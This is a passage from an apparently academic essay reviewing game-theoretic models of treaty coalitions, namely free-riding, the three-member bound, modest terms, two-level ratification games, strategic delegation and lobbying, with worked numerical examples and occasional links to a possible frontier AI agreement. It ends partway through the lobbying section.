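# Critiques of the unitary rational state in models of treaty coalitions, and what they imply for frontier AI agreements

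## What coalition models assume about states, and what they predict

Coalition models are small mathematical games that economists use to study when sovereign states will join a treaty and how much they will do under it. No world government can force a state to sign or to stay, so economists look for self-enforcing agreements, which each member prefers to stay in without being compelled. Most of this work concerns pollution, especially greenhouse gases. A cut in one country's emissions benefits every country, including those that cut nothing, so each government has a reason to free-ride, which means enjoying the benefits of others' contributions without making its own. Other global public goods create the same incentive. Restraint in developing the most capable AI systems may be one of them, if it lowers a danger that all countries share. A frontier AI agreement, in which states would limit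 or control that development, would then face the same problem.

These models are best known for predicting that ambitious agreements will have very few members. Critics object that the models treat each state as a single person with settled interests. Real states contain legislatures that must approve treaties, lobbies that pay to shape them, and voters who can replace the government that signed. States also respond to norms and to one another's example. Whether any of this overturns the prediction depends on what produces the prediction, which we can find out with a model simple enough to solve by hand.

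### Joining first, contributing second

The standard game has two stages. In the first, all states decide simultaneously whether to join the treaty. In the second, members choose the contributions that maximise their combined payoff, and each outsider chooses the contribution that maximises its own. States can work out the second stage in advance, so when deciding whether to join, each knows what joining will cost and how the others will respond. *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus 2008) lists the other assumptions of the basic version: there is a single treaty open to any state, states decide only once whether to join, members do not pay each other, and every state knows the costs and benefits.

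A coalition counts as stable if no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). Economists took these conditions from the study of cartels, where a firm faces a similar choice between restricting its output along with the others and selling more at the high price they maintain. Both conditions apply to one state moving alone. If a member leaves, the remaining members keep the treaty but contribute somewhat less, to suit the smaller membership.

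Three papers of the early 1990s established the pessimistic result. Hoel (1992), in *International Environment Conventions*, illustrates it with a model of 100 countries that differ in how much they care about the environment. The treaty sets the same emissions for every member, at the level the median member prefers. If each country joins whenever the treaty leaves it better off than no treaty, 67 countries join and cut their emissions by 45 percent. If each country instead compares joining with staying outside while the others go ahead, as a free-rider would, two countries join and reduce their emissions from 0.99 to 0.98 of the uncontrolled level.

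*Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) likewise found that stable coalitions exist but include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Transfers between countries can enlarge these coalitions, but only with some form of commitment. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) used two different models, one of them an infinitely repeated game. In both, when many countries share the resource, agreements achieve little more than countries would without cooperating.

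### Why the benchmark coalition stops at three

The simplest version of the argument comes from a survey chapter, Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*. State i receives the payoff

aX − (k + x)²/2

where x is its own contribution, X is the sum of all contributions, a is the value of a unit to each state, and k is the state's cost parameter. The first term is the benefit from what everyone does. The second is the cost of what the state does itself, and it climbs faster and faster as x grows.

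A state on its own gains a from one more unit and pays k + x for it, so it contributes x = a − k, where the two are equal. The m members of a treaty count the benefit to all of them, so each unit is worth ma and each member contributes ma − k. The treaty's depth is how much more each member contributes than it would alone, which is (m − 1)a. Its breadth is the number of members, m.

Now let one member consider leaving. Its own contribution would fall by (m − 1)a. Each of the m − 1 remaining members would have one partner fewer to take into account and would cut its contribution by a, which makes another (m − 1)a in all. Total contributions fall by 2(m − 1)a, and the leaver loses a times that, or 2(m − 1)a². What it saves is the difference in cost between the two levels, (m² − 1)a²/2. Staying pays only if

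2(m − 1) ≥ (m² − 1)/2

and dividing both sides by m − 1 leaves 4 ≥ m + 1, so m can be at most 3. With a = 1 the comparison runs as follows.

| Members (m) | Benefit of staying | Cost of staying | Does staying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Just breaks even |
| 4 | 6 | 7.5 | No |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | No |
| 10 | 18 | 49.5 | No |

The benefit of staying grows in proportion to membership, while the cost grows roughly with its square. At three members, each state is indifferent between staying and leaving. A coalition of two is therefore also stable, because a third state would gain nothing by joining. Having no coalition is stable too, because a state that joins an empty treaty changes nothing.

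Neither the value parameter a nor the cost parameter k appears in the bound. The value a multiplies both sides and cancels, which Harstad (2024) singles out as striking in a companion chapter, *On International Cooperation*. If the problem becomes twice as serious, a doubles and each member does twice as much beyond its solo level, but the treaty still has three members. A state with a high k contributes less, but by the same amount inside the treaty and outside it, so k affects neither breadth nor depth. This matters whenever a critic argues that domestic politics makes contributions more expensive.

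A treaty with three members achieves little. In a world of 100 states with a = 1 and k = 0, each state contributes 1 without a treaty, for a total of 100. With the treaty, each member contributes 3 and the total rises to 106. The total that would maximise the joint welfare of all 100 states is 10,000. The treaty also benefits outsiders more than members. Compared with no treaty, each member is better off by 2 and each outsider by 6.

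The number three should not be given much weight, because it depends on the quadratic cost function. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, gets three members with quadratic payoffs and two with logarithmic ones, and Harstad cites work by Karp and Simon in which other functions allow much larger coalitions. Adding realistic differences between countries does not generally help, however. Finus's 2008 review reports simulations with a climate model of twelve world regions, in which full cooperation would yield three times the welfare of no cooperation, but no coalition is stable under the basic rules. Countries that can cut emissions cheaply, such as China in that model, would make many of a coalition's cuts and receive little of the benefit, so they would leave.

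The results above concern which states join a treaty, and the benchmark assumes that members then comply. Harstad examines compliance by letting the game repeat, with a single breach ending cooperation permanently. Full compliance is then in the interest of any state that values the next period at least half as much as the present one, and this threshold is the same for three members as for thirty. In this model, at least, large treaties are hard to form, but reasonably patient states find them no harder to comply with than small ones.

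### Three premises about the state

Economists who work with these models know that the states in them are artificial. In the standard game, each government maximises national welfare without having to go through a domestic process first. Finus calls such governments benevolent dictators. Marchiori, Dietz and Tavoni (2017), in *Domestic politics and the formation of international environmental agreements*, write that virtually all of this literature assumes states to be "monolithic entities", and Harstad introduces domestic politics by remarking that "countries are not unitary players". This criticism treats three premises as one, although each can fail separately.

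The first premise is that the state is a single actor that negotiates the treaty, approves it, pays for it and carries it out. Robert Putnam disputes this. He describes diplomacy as a two-level game, played abroad and at home at once, in which a legislature with different preferences may have to ratify what the negotiator brings back. Models of lobbying also drop the premise, because in them pressure from industry and environmental groups can make the government's decision differ from the national interest.

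Second, the models assume that a state counts only its own material welfare, meaning the benefits and costs in the payoff formula. Lobbying is a problem for this assumption too, because a government that values campaign contributions is maximising something besides welfare. Scholars of norms challenge it more directly, arguing that states also care about their standing and about what other states consider proper behaviour. Some economists have already added such a motive to the game. Finus describes two models in which an outsider suffers a loss that grows with the number of members. Coalitions do get larger in these models, though he observes that the result follows almost by assumption. He also reports a survey by Lange and colleagues of people working on climate policy in governments and international organisations. The 230 respondents said that fairness mattered, but they tended to favour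 the fairness principles that would cost their own countries least. A stated concern for others can therefore reflect self-interest, which gives the own-welfare assumption some support.

The last premise is that states' preferences stay fixed over time and do not depend on what other states do. Elections undermine the assumption of fixed preferences, because the government that signs a treaty may not be the one that has to comply. Public fear also undermines it, because it can change what voters want within a few years. Norm cascades and leadership by example undermine the assumption of independence. In a norm cascade, states adopt a standard because many others already have. A state leads by example when it acts first and unconditionally in the hope that others will follow. In the benchmark model, an outsider contributes a − k whatever anyone else does, so a leader's example cannot change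 the outsider's contribution.

Modellers defend these premises as deliberate. Finus argues that a model with too many layers yields no sensible conclusions, and that researchers should replace simple assumptions with realistic ones step by step. He acknowledges that the political process behind governments' positions is missing and leaves it for later work. Harstad adds that climate agreements offer only two real observations, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, so researchers have to rely heavily on theory. He interprets the single benevolent decision-maker as the case in which voters succeed in electing a government that acts on their behalf. He grants that altruism and reciprocity matter a great deal in daily life, but says they are harder to find in tough international policymaking.

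This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it leaves open whether the method's predictions are correct. An unrealistic premise does not undermine a prediction that would be the same without it. A critic who shows that real states are divided, moralistic or changeable therefore also has to work out whether building this into the model changes the bound of three.

### Large treaties and modest terms

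The size of many actual treaties is the strongest prompt for questioning the assumption that states are unitary and rational. Almost every country signed the Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of a treaty with both high participation and real achievements. Such cases might suggest that states don't calculate as the model assumes, and that domestic politics or norms lead them to join.

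Finus and Maus (2008), in *Modesty May Pay!*, keep the unitary, self-interested state but drop the assumption that members choose the contributions that maximise their joint payoff. Members may agree to smaller contributions, and these less demanding terms give a state less reason to stay out.

The benchmark model shows how strong the effect is. Let each member count its own benefit in full and the benefits of the other members at a weight w between 0 and 1. Each then contributes a + w(m − 1)a − k. A member that leaves lowers its own contribution by w(m − 1)a and that of each former partner by wa. The same comparison as before gives

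m ≤ 1 + 2/w

The bound is three when w = 1, as expected. It rises to five when w = 0.5 and eleven when w = 0.2.

Under modest terms in this sense, each member can still do as much as a member of the small, ambitious treaty. At the bound, w(m − 1) equals 2, so each member does 2a more than it would have done alone, whether there are three members or eleven. But this is a smaller share of what the larger group would jointly prefer, which for eleven members is an increase of 10a each. In the world of 100 states, the treaty of eleven raises the total to 122, compared with 106 for the treaty of three, and leaves each member 18 better off than with no treaty, compared with 2. At a weight of about 0.02, all 100 states join and the total is about 300, still far below 10,000. A treaty can therefore have universal membership and deliver about 2 percent of the possible improvement, even if every state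 behaves as the theory assumes.

Finus's 2004 working paper reaches similar conclusions when the discount also applies to a member's own benefit. The coalition grows from three members to five when the weight falls to 0.65, and total emissions fall as membership rises. Finus also asks whether self-interested states would choose such terms. If a small ambitious treaty already exists, outsiders will join under a weaker one only if total emissions fall, and in that case everybody gains, including the original members. If no treaty exists, the outcome is less certain, because countries could in principle settle on weak terms that are worse for the world than a small ambitious treaty.

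The terms also have to hold after states have joined. Once all eleven members were inside, they would jointly gain by raising w to 1, and a state that expected this would not join. The bargaining procedure may help keep the terms modest. Harstad (2023), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, finds that the way countries bargain influences how many take part, and derives predictions that fit the move from Kyoto to Paris. Countries negotiated Kyoto's targets top-down, but under the Paris Agreement each country pledges its own contribution, a procedure that goes with shallower commitments and wider membership.

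Actual treaties are at least compatible with this account. Nearly every state signed the Framework Convention, which contained no specific obligations to cut emissions. When the Kyoto Protocol introduced some, Finus counts only 38 states that accepted them. A 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides called on countries only to freeze their emissions at the previous year's level. Finus also cites empirical work estimating that even the reductions agreed in the Montreal Protocol were below the optimal level. This evidence does not prove that modest terms caused the high participation, because reluctant legislatures or industry lobbies could also have weakened the targets.

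Models of unitary states can also produce large coalitions without relying on modest terms. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the small-coalition view with a more optimistic one, on which all countries can belong to one stable treaty. A common version of the optimistic view assumes that if some countries leave, the others stop cooperating altogether. Under that assumption, in the benchmark with a = 1, a state leaving a treaty of four would lose 12 instead of 6. It would save only 7.5 by leaving, so it would stay. But the three remaining states do better if they keep cooperating, so their threat to stop is hard to believe. A milder variant gives states foresight. Harstad explains that a member of a five-state treaty may stay because it expects its exit to trigger another, shrinking the treaty to three. By that reasoning, the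 stable sizes are 3, 5, 8, 13, 20 and so on.

High participation alone does not refute the models, because the members of a hundred-member treaty may do little that they would not have done anyway. The same test applies to each objection to the unitary state. Accounting for an objection may add breadth to the predicted treaty, by making it worthwhile for a fourth member to stay on full terms. It may add depth, by getting members to do more than 2a beyond their solo level, which is the most the benchmark can sustain at any w. It may do both, or it may describe states more accurately without changing either prediction.

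## Ratification and negotiators as a two-level game

Putnam (1988) introduced the two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*. At Level I, the leader negotiates a tentative deal with foreign governments. At Level II, the people at home whose consent it requires decide whether to ratify it.

### Win-sets and what determines their size

Putnam uses "ratification" broadly. It covers the two-thirds Senate vote that a US treaty needs, a trade union's decision to go along with an austerity programme, and the Japanese military's say over the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Dictatorships therefore have ratifiers too. Any amendment reopens the talks, so ratifiers can only accept or reject a deal. They compare it with no deal, even if they would prefer a better one. A country's win-set is the set of all international deals that its ratifiers would approve. Two governments can conclude a deal only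 if it lies in both win-sets.

The size of a win-set depends partly on what ratifiers lose if there is no agreement. Those with little to lose accept fewer possible agreements, so Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to sign fewer of them. Public controversy can also shrink the win-set by drawing in people with little at stake. A two-thirds rule for ratification narrows it, while strong party discipline widens it. Negotiators can also widen it themselves. The Carter White House offered public works projects to wavering senators to win their votes for the Panama Canal Treaty. Such an offer works if it changes a deciding vote, whatever it is worth to the country as a whole.

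Leaders also have their own preferences, and a deal that would pass at home can still fail because the leader dislikes it. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 percent of the Senate and the public would have accepted the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have tolerated but President Wilson would not accept.

The two-level game account distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government reneges because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it wants to keep its word but cannot get the deal ratified. Coalition models include only voluntary defection. They rely on the threat of losing later cooperation to prevent it, but that threat cannot help a government that has already lost the ratification vote.

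Putnam's best-known claim, which he takes from Thomas Schelling, is that a small win-set can be an advantage. A negotiator can resist further concessions by credibly saying that the legislature would reject them. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But if the win-set shrinks too far, it no longer overlaps with the other side's, and no deal is possible.

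### What a reluctant ratifier gains and loses

Harstad turns this claim into a formula for two countries. With a = 1 and k = 0, each country would contribute 1 on its own. The governments negotiate a deal with total contributions of 4, which maximises their joint payoff, and bargain only over how much each contributes. Without ratifiers, each contributes 2.

Now suppose that one country's legislature has a higher cost parameter, r, than its government. It approves the deal only if it prefers it to no deal, which caps the country's contribution at

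√(2a(X − X₀) + (r + x₀)²) − r

where X is the agreed total, X₀ the total without a deal, and x₀ the country's own contribution without one. With these numbers the cap is √(4 + (r + 1)²) − r. The other country has no separate ratifier, but it too must prefer the deal to nothing, so it will give at most 2.24.

| Ratifier's cost parameter | Most the ratifier accepts | Least the other must then give | Outcome |
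|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Equal split |
| 1 | 1.83 | 2.17 | Deal favours the constrained country |
| 1.24 | 1.76 | 2.24 | Last possible deal |
| 2 | 1.61 | 2.39 | No deal |

A mildly reluctant ratifier changes nothing. A ratifier with a parameter of 1 raises its government's payoff from 2 to 2.33 and lowers the other country's to 1.64, barely above the 1.5 that each would get with no deal. The constrained country gains at its partner's expense in this way only when the parameter is between about 0.5 and 1.24. The total stays at 4 throughout, so the treaty gets no deeper.

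The breakdown at 2 happens because the governments insist on a total of 4. If they settled for a total of 3, with the constrained country giving 1.3 and the other 1.7, both sides would approve. So when the terms are adjustable, a reluctant ratifier makes the treaty shallower before making it impossible.

Governments that understand this have a reason to make their own ratifiers harder to satisfy. In Harstad's analysis, if both governments do so and each can predict almost exactly what the other will accept, their efforts cancel out and the split is equal again. If real uncertainty remains, each side still has a reason to demand more, and the talks may fail even though both would have gained from a deal.

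### When negotiators cannot predict the vote

Uncertainty also affects how much negotiators ask for. *Negotiating environmental agreements under ratification constraints* (Köke and Lange, 2017) combines Putnam's two levels with a coalition model of many countries. In the model, negotiators do not know how much each country's pivotal voter will value the treaty at the time of the vote. An earlier draft, *Negotiating Environmental Agreements under Ratification Uncertainty* (Köke and Lange, 2013), gives the example of nuclear accidents such as Chernobyl and Fukushima, which changed voters' views of nuclear power. An election between signature and ratification could have a similar effect.

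A smaller commitment is more likely to pass, so negotiators trade some depth for a better chance of ratification. As they become less certain of what voters will accept, the commitment they request can first fall and then rise. To illustrate this mechanism with the benchmark's numbers, suppose that negotiators in three countries value a unit at 1, voters everywhere value it at 0.6, and a treaty takes effect only if all three countries ratify. If the negotiators know the voters' value, they ask each country for 1.6 beyond its solo level, the most that voters will accept, although the negotiators would prefer 2. If the voters' value could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, the best request falls to 1, which is certain to pass. With a range from 0.3 to 0.9 it rises to about 1.2, and with a range from −0.4 to 1.6 to about 1.7. When voters are that unpredictable, asking for less hardly improves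 the odds, so negotiators ask for roughly what they want and accept that the vote may fail.

The draft assumes that all countries are already taking part in the negotiations. In the published article, Köke and Lange also find reasons to expect more countries to join than models of unitary states predict. Harstad connects this with Finus and Maus's result, reasoning that uncertain ratification leads negotiators to lower their ambitions and that modest terms attract more members.

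There is an offsetting effect, which shows up when a ratifier enters the benchmark itself. Let the ratifier's cost parameter exceed the government's by g, while the government still decides what the country does outside the treaty. The ratifier assumes that the others will go ahead without its country. For the ratifier, every extra unit costs g more than it does for the government, and the bound on membership becomes

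m ≤ 1 + 2(1 − g/a)/w

where w is again the weight that members give to one another's benefits. The cost parameter dropped out of the benchmark's bound, but a gap between two actors inside the state does not. With a = 1 and g = 0.5, full terms support two members instead of three, and w has to fall below 0.5 before the treaty has more than three. At w = 0.2 it has six members instead of eleven, each doing 1 more than it would alone instead of 2. In a world of 100 states that raises the total from 100 to 106, exactly what the ambitious treaty of three achieved with no ratifiers at all.

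Reluctant ratifiers can lead more countries to join a treaty, but only if they push the negotiators towards terms modest enough to offset the ratifiers' own reluctance to join. An eager ratifier does not help at this stage, because the government must still want to sign.

### Choosing who negotiates

Instead of relying on a tough legislature, voters can send a negotiator who is tougher than they are. This is strategic delegation, and in Harstad's version it destroys the treaty. Suppose that a typical voter has cost parameter k and picks a delegate with parameter d. In a treaty of m members the delegate contributes ma − d. The other members' contributions depend on how much each unit benefits the group, and the delegate's dislike of costs does not alter that. The voter therefore only has to ask how much the country should give, taking the others' contributions as settled, and the answer is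 the solo level, a − k. A delegate with parameter

d = (m − 1)a + k

contributes precisely this much.

With a = 1, k = 0 and three members, the voter picks a delegate with parameter 2, who contributes 3 − 2 = 1. When every country does the same, each contributes what it would have contributed with no treaty, whether the treaty has three members or a hundred. An outside observer might still call the treaty a success, because this delegate would have contributed −1 acting alone, so the treaty seems to have raised a hard-liner's contribution by 2 units.

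Harstad warns that the exact cancellation is specific to this model. Spycher and Winkler (2022), in *Strategic delegation in the formation of modest international environmental agreements*, show that the outcome depends heavily on what delegates disagree about and when voters appoint them. In their model, delegates differ in how seriously they take environmental damage, and members of the "modest" treaty count only a fraction γ of the damage to the group, including their own.

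Voters then have two opposing motives. The first is to appoint a delegate less concerned than themselves, because other countries will cut more if this country commits to high emissions. (The benchmark rules this out, since no state there responds to another's contribution.) The second, which exists only inside a modest treaty, is to appoint a delegate more concerned than themselves. Partners adjust their emissions to the damage that a delegate reports caring about, so a greener delegate gets them to cut more. If γ drops from 1 to 0.5, voters appoint delegates who care twice as much.

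In what Spycher and Winkler call the weak delegation game, voters first decide whether to join the treaty and then appoint a delegate. They choose greener delegates, which completely offsets the treaty's modest terms. The treaty becomes as demanding as it would be if γ were 1, and so has as few members. Harstad presents this result as in line with his own, but delegates in his model remove the treaty's depth, while those in Spycher and Winkler's restore it and so reduce membership.

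The strong delegation game reverses the order, so voters appoint delegates first, and the delegates then decide on both membership and emissions. If γ is low enough, every delegate wants to join. Voters foresee this and appoint delegates so worried about damage that a treaty the delegates consider undemanding achieves what the voters consider the global optimum. This treaty is both broad and deep, a combination the benchmark rules out. It depends on voters in every country giving up control over membership, because a voter who kept it would prefer to stay out while the others joined. A constitution that reserves ratification for the legislature leaves the membership decision with the people who delegate the negotiating, so it resembles the weak game more closely.

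The offsetting in the weak game also depends on how modesty is modeled. In the benchmark's version, members discount one another's benefits but count their own in full. A voter who appoints a delegate with inflated concern then bears all of the extra effort at home, while each partner contributes only the fraction w of it. The voter does best with a delegate who values the good exactly as the voter does. The treaty of eleven at w = 0.2 would therefore survive this kind of delegation, but not the kind in which voters choose a delegate for disliking costs.

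### Several vetoes after ratification

A state with several veto players, actors who must all agree before policy can change, is slow to join a treaty. Harstad points out that it is also slow to leave. If the president and the legislature must both agree to abandon a commitment, the state keeps it until the one more attached to it is willing to leave.

In the repeated version of the benchmark, with three treaty members and a = 1, a government with a cost parameter of k = 0 complies, as before, if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. For the same commitments, an actor with k = 0.5 would need to value the next period at least 0.75 times as much as the present, while one with k = −0.5, who sees some local benefit in contributing, needs only 0.25. If a violation requires the consent of all three actors, the 0.25 threshold applies, so even a fairly impatient state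 complies.

Harstad suggests this is one reason democracies negotiate more treaties than other states. Foreign governments have more reason to make concessions to a country that cannot easily change course.

But the same rigidity makes the first step harder. In another of Harstad's examples, two veto players consider a policy whose future benefit is unknown, and either can block its repeal. If the policy costs one player 0.3 and the other 0.7, and its future benefit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the reluctant player will not agree today unless the present benefit exceeds 0.78. The extra 0.08 is the expected cost of being stuck with a policy that this player would later want to drop. This margin grows as the veto players' positions move further apart. Veto players make a treaty more durable only if the law requires their consent for withdrawal. A legislature that must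 approve entry but has no say over exit makes joining harder without making the commitment firmer.

### The Senate and the Kyoto Protocol

In 1997, before governments met in Kyoto to set binding limits on greenhouse gases, the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution. It opposed any agreement that limited American emissions without imposing new commitments on developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the US economy. The Senate had in effect published the limits of the American win-set. If domestic constraints help negotiators win concessions, this should have secured generous terms for the United States.

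The negotiators agreed on a treaty outside those limits. Developing countries refused binding targets, and the United States accepted a 7 percent cut in emissions from 1990 levels, against 8 percent for the European Union. According to McLean and Stone, in *The Kyoto Protocol*, European negotiators thought the resolution was a bargaining tactic and assumed that President Clinton could bully or buy his way to the votes. Clinton did not think he could, and he never submitted the treaty to the Senate. Up to that point the case looks like involuntary defection. It became voluntary in March 2001, when the new Bush administration chose to reject the protocol.

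The American withdrawal gave Russia more bargaining power. The protocol could take effect only if the ratifying countries included industrialised states responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, they could not reach that threshold unless Russia ratified. At a conference in Marrakesh in 2001, Russia obtained nearly double its previous credit for managing forests, which raised its effective limit to 105 percent of 1990 emissions, but it still delayed ratification. The average limit across all countries with targets loosened from 96.6 to 101 percent of 1990 levels. One country's failure to ratify thus removed the largest emitter from the treaty and also weakened the emission limits.

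McLean and Stone also tested the two-level account statistically. If it is right, countries where ratification looked difficult in 1997 should have received easier quotas, and countries with easier quotas should have ratified sooner. They found neither pattern. Membership of the European Union, or an application to join it, predicted fast ratification. The applicants also accepted tighter quotas, because joining the Union required them to adopt its treaties. The rich countries outside the Union, including the United States, had to cut emissions by an average of 194 million tonnes below their projected levels, while the other countries with targets had an average of 39 million tonnes to spare.

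This counts against the claim that constrained negotiators bargain better. But only 36 countries had targets, 27 of them EU members or applicants, and a test on so few cases could easily miss a real effect. Some of the findings support the rest of Putnam's argument, because domestic institutions did affect who ratified and when, even if they did not visibly affect the terms. Among the countries with targets, parliamentary systems ratified faster than presidential ones, and an opposition majority in the lower house caused delay.

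Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, support that point with a broader sample of about 160 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. Requiring legislative approval by simple majority made no significant difference to ratification. Requiring a supermajority reduced the odds of ratifying in a given year by about a third, and this result was not due to the United States alone. The odds of ratification were almost 24 percent lower for "hard" treaties, with features such as precise targets, monitoring and procedures for settling disputes, than for "soft" ones. Less demanding treaties do seem to attract more ratifications, although hardness here measures how strictly a treaty binds, not its depth.

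### When domestic division helps

Putnam's leading example is the successful Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments carried out almost all of these promises. In each government, a faction had already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but had been too weak to get it adopted. Chancellor Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus but pretended to be reluctant and let himself be pushed into it.

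Putnam traces the difference between Bonn and harder cases to what people at home disagree about. On some issues, they all want their own country to concede as little as possible and differ only over how much risk of a breakdown to accept. He puts the Panama Canal and nuclear arms talks in this group. On these issues, opposition at home only makes failure more likely. On other issues, some groups want what the foreign government is asking for, and division can widen the win-set. Suppose 45 percent of ratifiers would accept only deal A, 45 percent would accept only deal B, and the remaining 10 percent prefer B but would take either. Both deals then pass with 55 percent. If 90 percent would accept only A, B cannot pass, and no deal can be ratified if the negotiator's foreign partners insist on B.

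The benchmark can represent what happened at Bonn as a cost parameter that is lower inside the treaty than outside it, because the agreement gives a domestic faction the backing it lacked. If membership lowers the parameter by h, staying pays when

2(m − 1) + h/a ≥ (m² − 1)/2

With a = 1, an h of 1.5 makes a fourth member willing to stay on full terms and raises each member's contribution by 1.5, so this domestic mechanism adds both breadth and depth. But the requirements are demanding, because a fifth member needs an h of 4 and the lower cost has to disappear if a country leaves. If a faction could win the argument at home without a treaty, it would lower the cost both inside and outside the coalition, which would still stop at three members. Putnam believes the Bonn policies would very probably not have gone ahead without the summit, though he admits that such a claim is hard to establish.

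Two-level politics can therefore enlarge an agreement when the treaty itself changes who wins at home, or when ratifiers whose approval is uncertain keep its commitments weak enough to attract new members. A ratifier that dislikes the cost more than the government does will block the agreement if the terms cannot be weakened enough to win its approval, as the US Senate did with Kyoto.

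## Domestic interest groups and who pays for restraint

Ratifiers and voters decide whether a treaty passes at home, and interest groups spend money to influence them. The groups that would pay for a treaty tend to be better organised than those that would benefit. Following the economist Mancur Olson, Harstad expects the beneficiaries of a public good to lobby badly because there are so many of them. The costs of cutting emissions fall mostly on a few large energy companies, much as the costs of a frontier AI agreement would fall on a few AI companies. Harstad cites work by Meng and Rode on Waxman–Markey, a climate bill that the US Congress considered in 2009 but did not pass. Their estimates suggest that firms expecting to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms expecting to gain.

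Lopsided lobbying of this kind makes a government do less on its own. Its effect on a treaty's membership is less clear, because it depends on when the lobbies make their offers and what they offer to pay for.

### Payments that depend on policy

Most models of lobbying build on Grossman and Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994), a model of trade policy. Each lobby first announces how much it will pay for each policy the government might choose, and the government then weighs these payments against national welfare. The payments represent campaign contributions and other legal support. A lobby might offer more for a weaker emissions target than for a stricter one, with the difference equal to what the weaker target would save its members. Economists call such offers truthful because they reflect what each policy is worth to the lobby. Bernheim and Whinston showed that a lobby loses essentially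 nothing by making truthful offers, whatever the other lobbies do.

To put this into the benchmark, let s be the share of those bearing the cost who belong to a lobby, and q the share of the beneficiaries who do. Suppose that the government values a dollar of contributions as much as a dollar of national welfare. It then chooses x to maximise

(1 + q)ax − (1 + s)(k + x)²/2

because it counts lobby members once as citizens and again as contributors. On its own, the country contributes a(1 + q)/(1 + s) − k. If the two sides are equally well organised, they cancel out and the government does what it would have done without lobbies. If everyone who bears the cost belongs to a lobby and no beneficiary does, then with a = 1 and k = 0 the country contributes 0.5 instead of 1.

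In this simple form, lobbying has the same effect as lowering *a*. The treaty still has only three members, but each does only 1 more than it would alone, instead of 2. In a world of 100 states, the treaty raises the total from 50 to 53 with lobbying, and from 100 to 106 without it.

An organised industry can also keep the cost of restraint high by not investing in cleaner technology. In Harstad's model, a government acting alone sets x = a − k, so the industry's cost, (k + x)²/2, is a²/2 whatever k is. If the industry finds a cheaper way to cut emissions, the government requires larger cuts, and the industry saves nothing. An organised industry therefore invests nothing, although separate firms that took the policy as given might well invest. A government that could commit to a fixed target would avoid this, which is one reason it might want a treaty to shield it from its own lobbies.

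### Why a business lobby can enlarge a treaty

Marchiori and colleagues reach a more surprising conclusion by looking at how much money the government collects inside the treaty and outside it. Every country in their model has a business lobby, which represents a share s of those who profit from emissions, and a green lobby, which represents a share q of those whom emissions harm. The countries are identical. Each government maximises

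(1 − γ) × national welfare + γ × contributions

where γ is the weight it gives to contributions. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount on damage in Spycher and Winkler's modest treaties.) At γ = 0.5 a dollar from a lobby counts as much as a dollar of welfare, as in the formula above.

Governments first decide whether to join. The lobbies then announce what they will pay for each level of emissions. Members set their emissions jointly, outsiders set theirs separately, and the lobbies pay. By assumption, the government bargains hard enough to collect from each lobby the whole difference between what the lobby gets and what it would have got if it had offered nothing and only the other lobby had paid.

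That difference is much larger inside a treaty. Suppose γ = 0.5 and there is a business lobby with s = 0.5 and no green lobby, again with a = 1 and k = 0. The government of a country outside the treaty would cut emissions by 1 if the lobby paid nothing, but cuts them by 0.67 when it pays. The lobby's share of the cost saving is 0.14, all of which it pays to the government. In a treaty of 15, the government would cut emissions by 15 without the lobby's money and by 10 with it. Because costs rise with the square of the cut, the lobby's share of the saving is 31.25, which it also pays in full.

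At this size, each country would gain about 31 if its government left the treaty and free-rode. The government stays because it would lose about 31 in contributions by leaving. By joining first, it has raised the contributions needed to influence it.

In the benchmark's terms, with γ = 0.5 and no green lobby, the bound on membership becomes

m ≤ 4/(1 − s − s²) − 1

which is three when s = 0. The table shows what this does in a world of 100 states.

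| Organised share of business (s) | Members | Each member contributes | Each outsider contributes | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 106 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3.3 | 0.83 | 93 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 5.7 | 0.71 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 207 |
| 0.62 | 100 | 62 | none left outside | about 6,170 |

The jump in the last row occurs because the cost of membership and the lobby's payment both grow with the square of the number of members. Once the payment grows at least as fast as the cost, no treaty is too large to hold together. This happens when s reaches (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. For other values of γ the threshold is

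s = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (√5 − 1)/2

At γ = 0.6 it falls to about 0.41. When γ is below about 0.38, it exceeds 1, so even a business lobby that represents everyone who profits from emissions cannot bring all states into the treaty.

More members do not always mean lower emissions. At s = 0.2 the treaty gains a fourth member, but the 96 outsiders each cut less than they would without a lobby, and total cuts fall from 106 to 93. Marchiori and colleagues find that the effect on emissions depends on the number of countries. If business is better organised than the greens and governments give contributions almost no weight, a slight increase in that weight raises total emissions when there are more than 14 countries and lowers them when there are fewer. The break-even number rises with γ. In one of their examples with 100 countries, emissions increase until γ is about 0.3, then fall as the coalition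 expands. They rise again after every country has joined, because more weight on contributions can no longer add members and only weakens the cuts.

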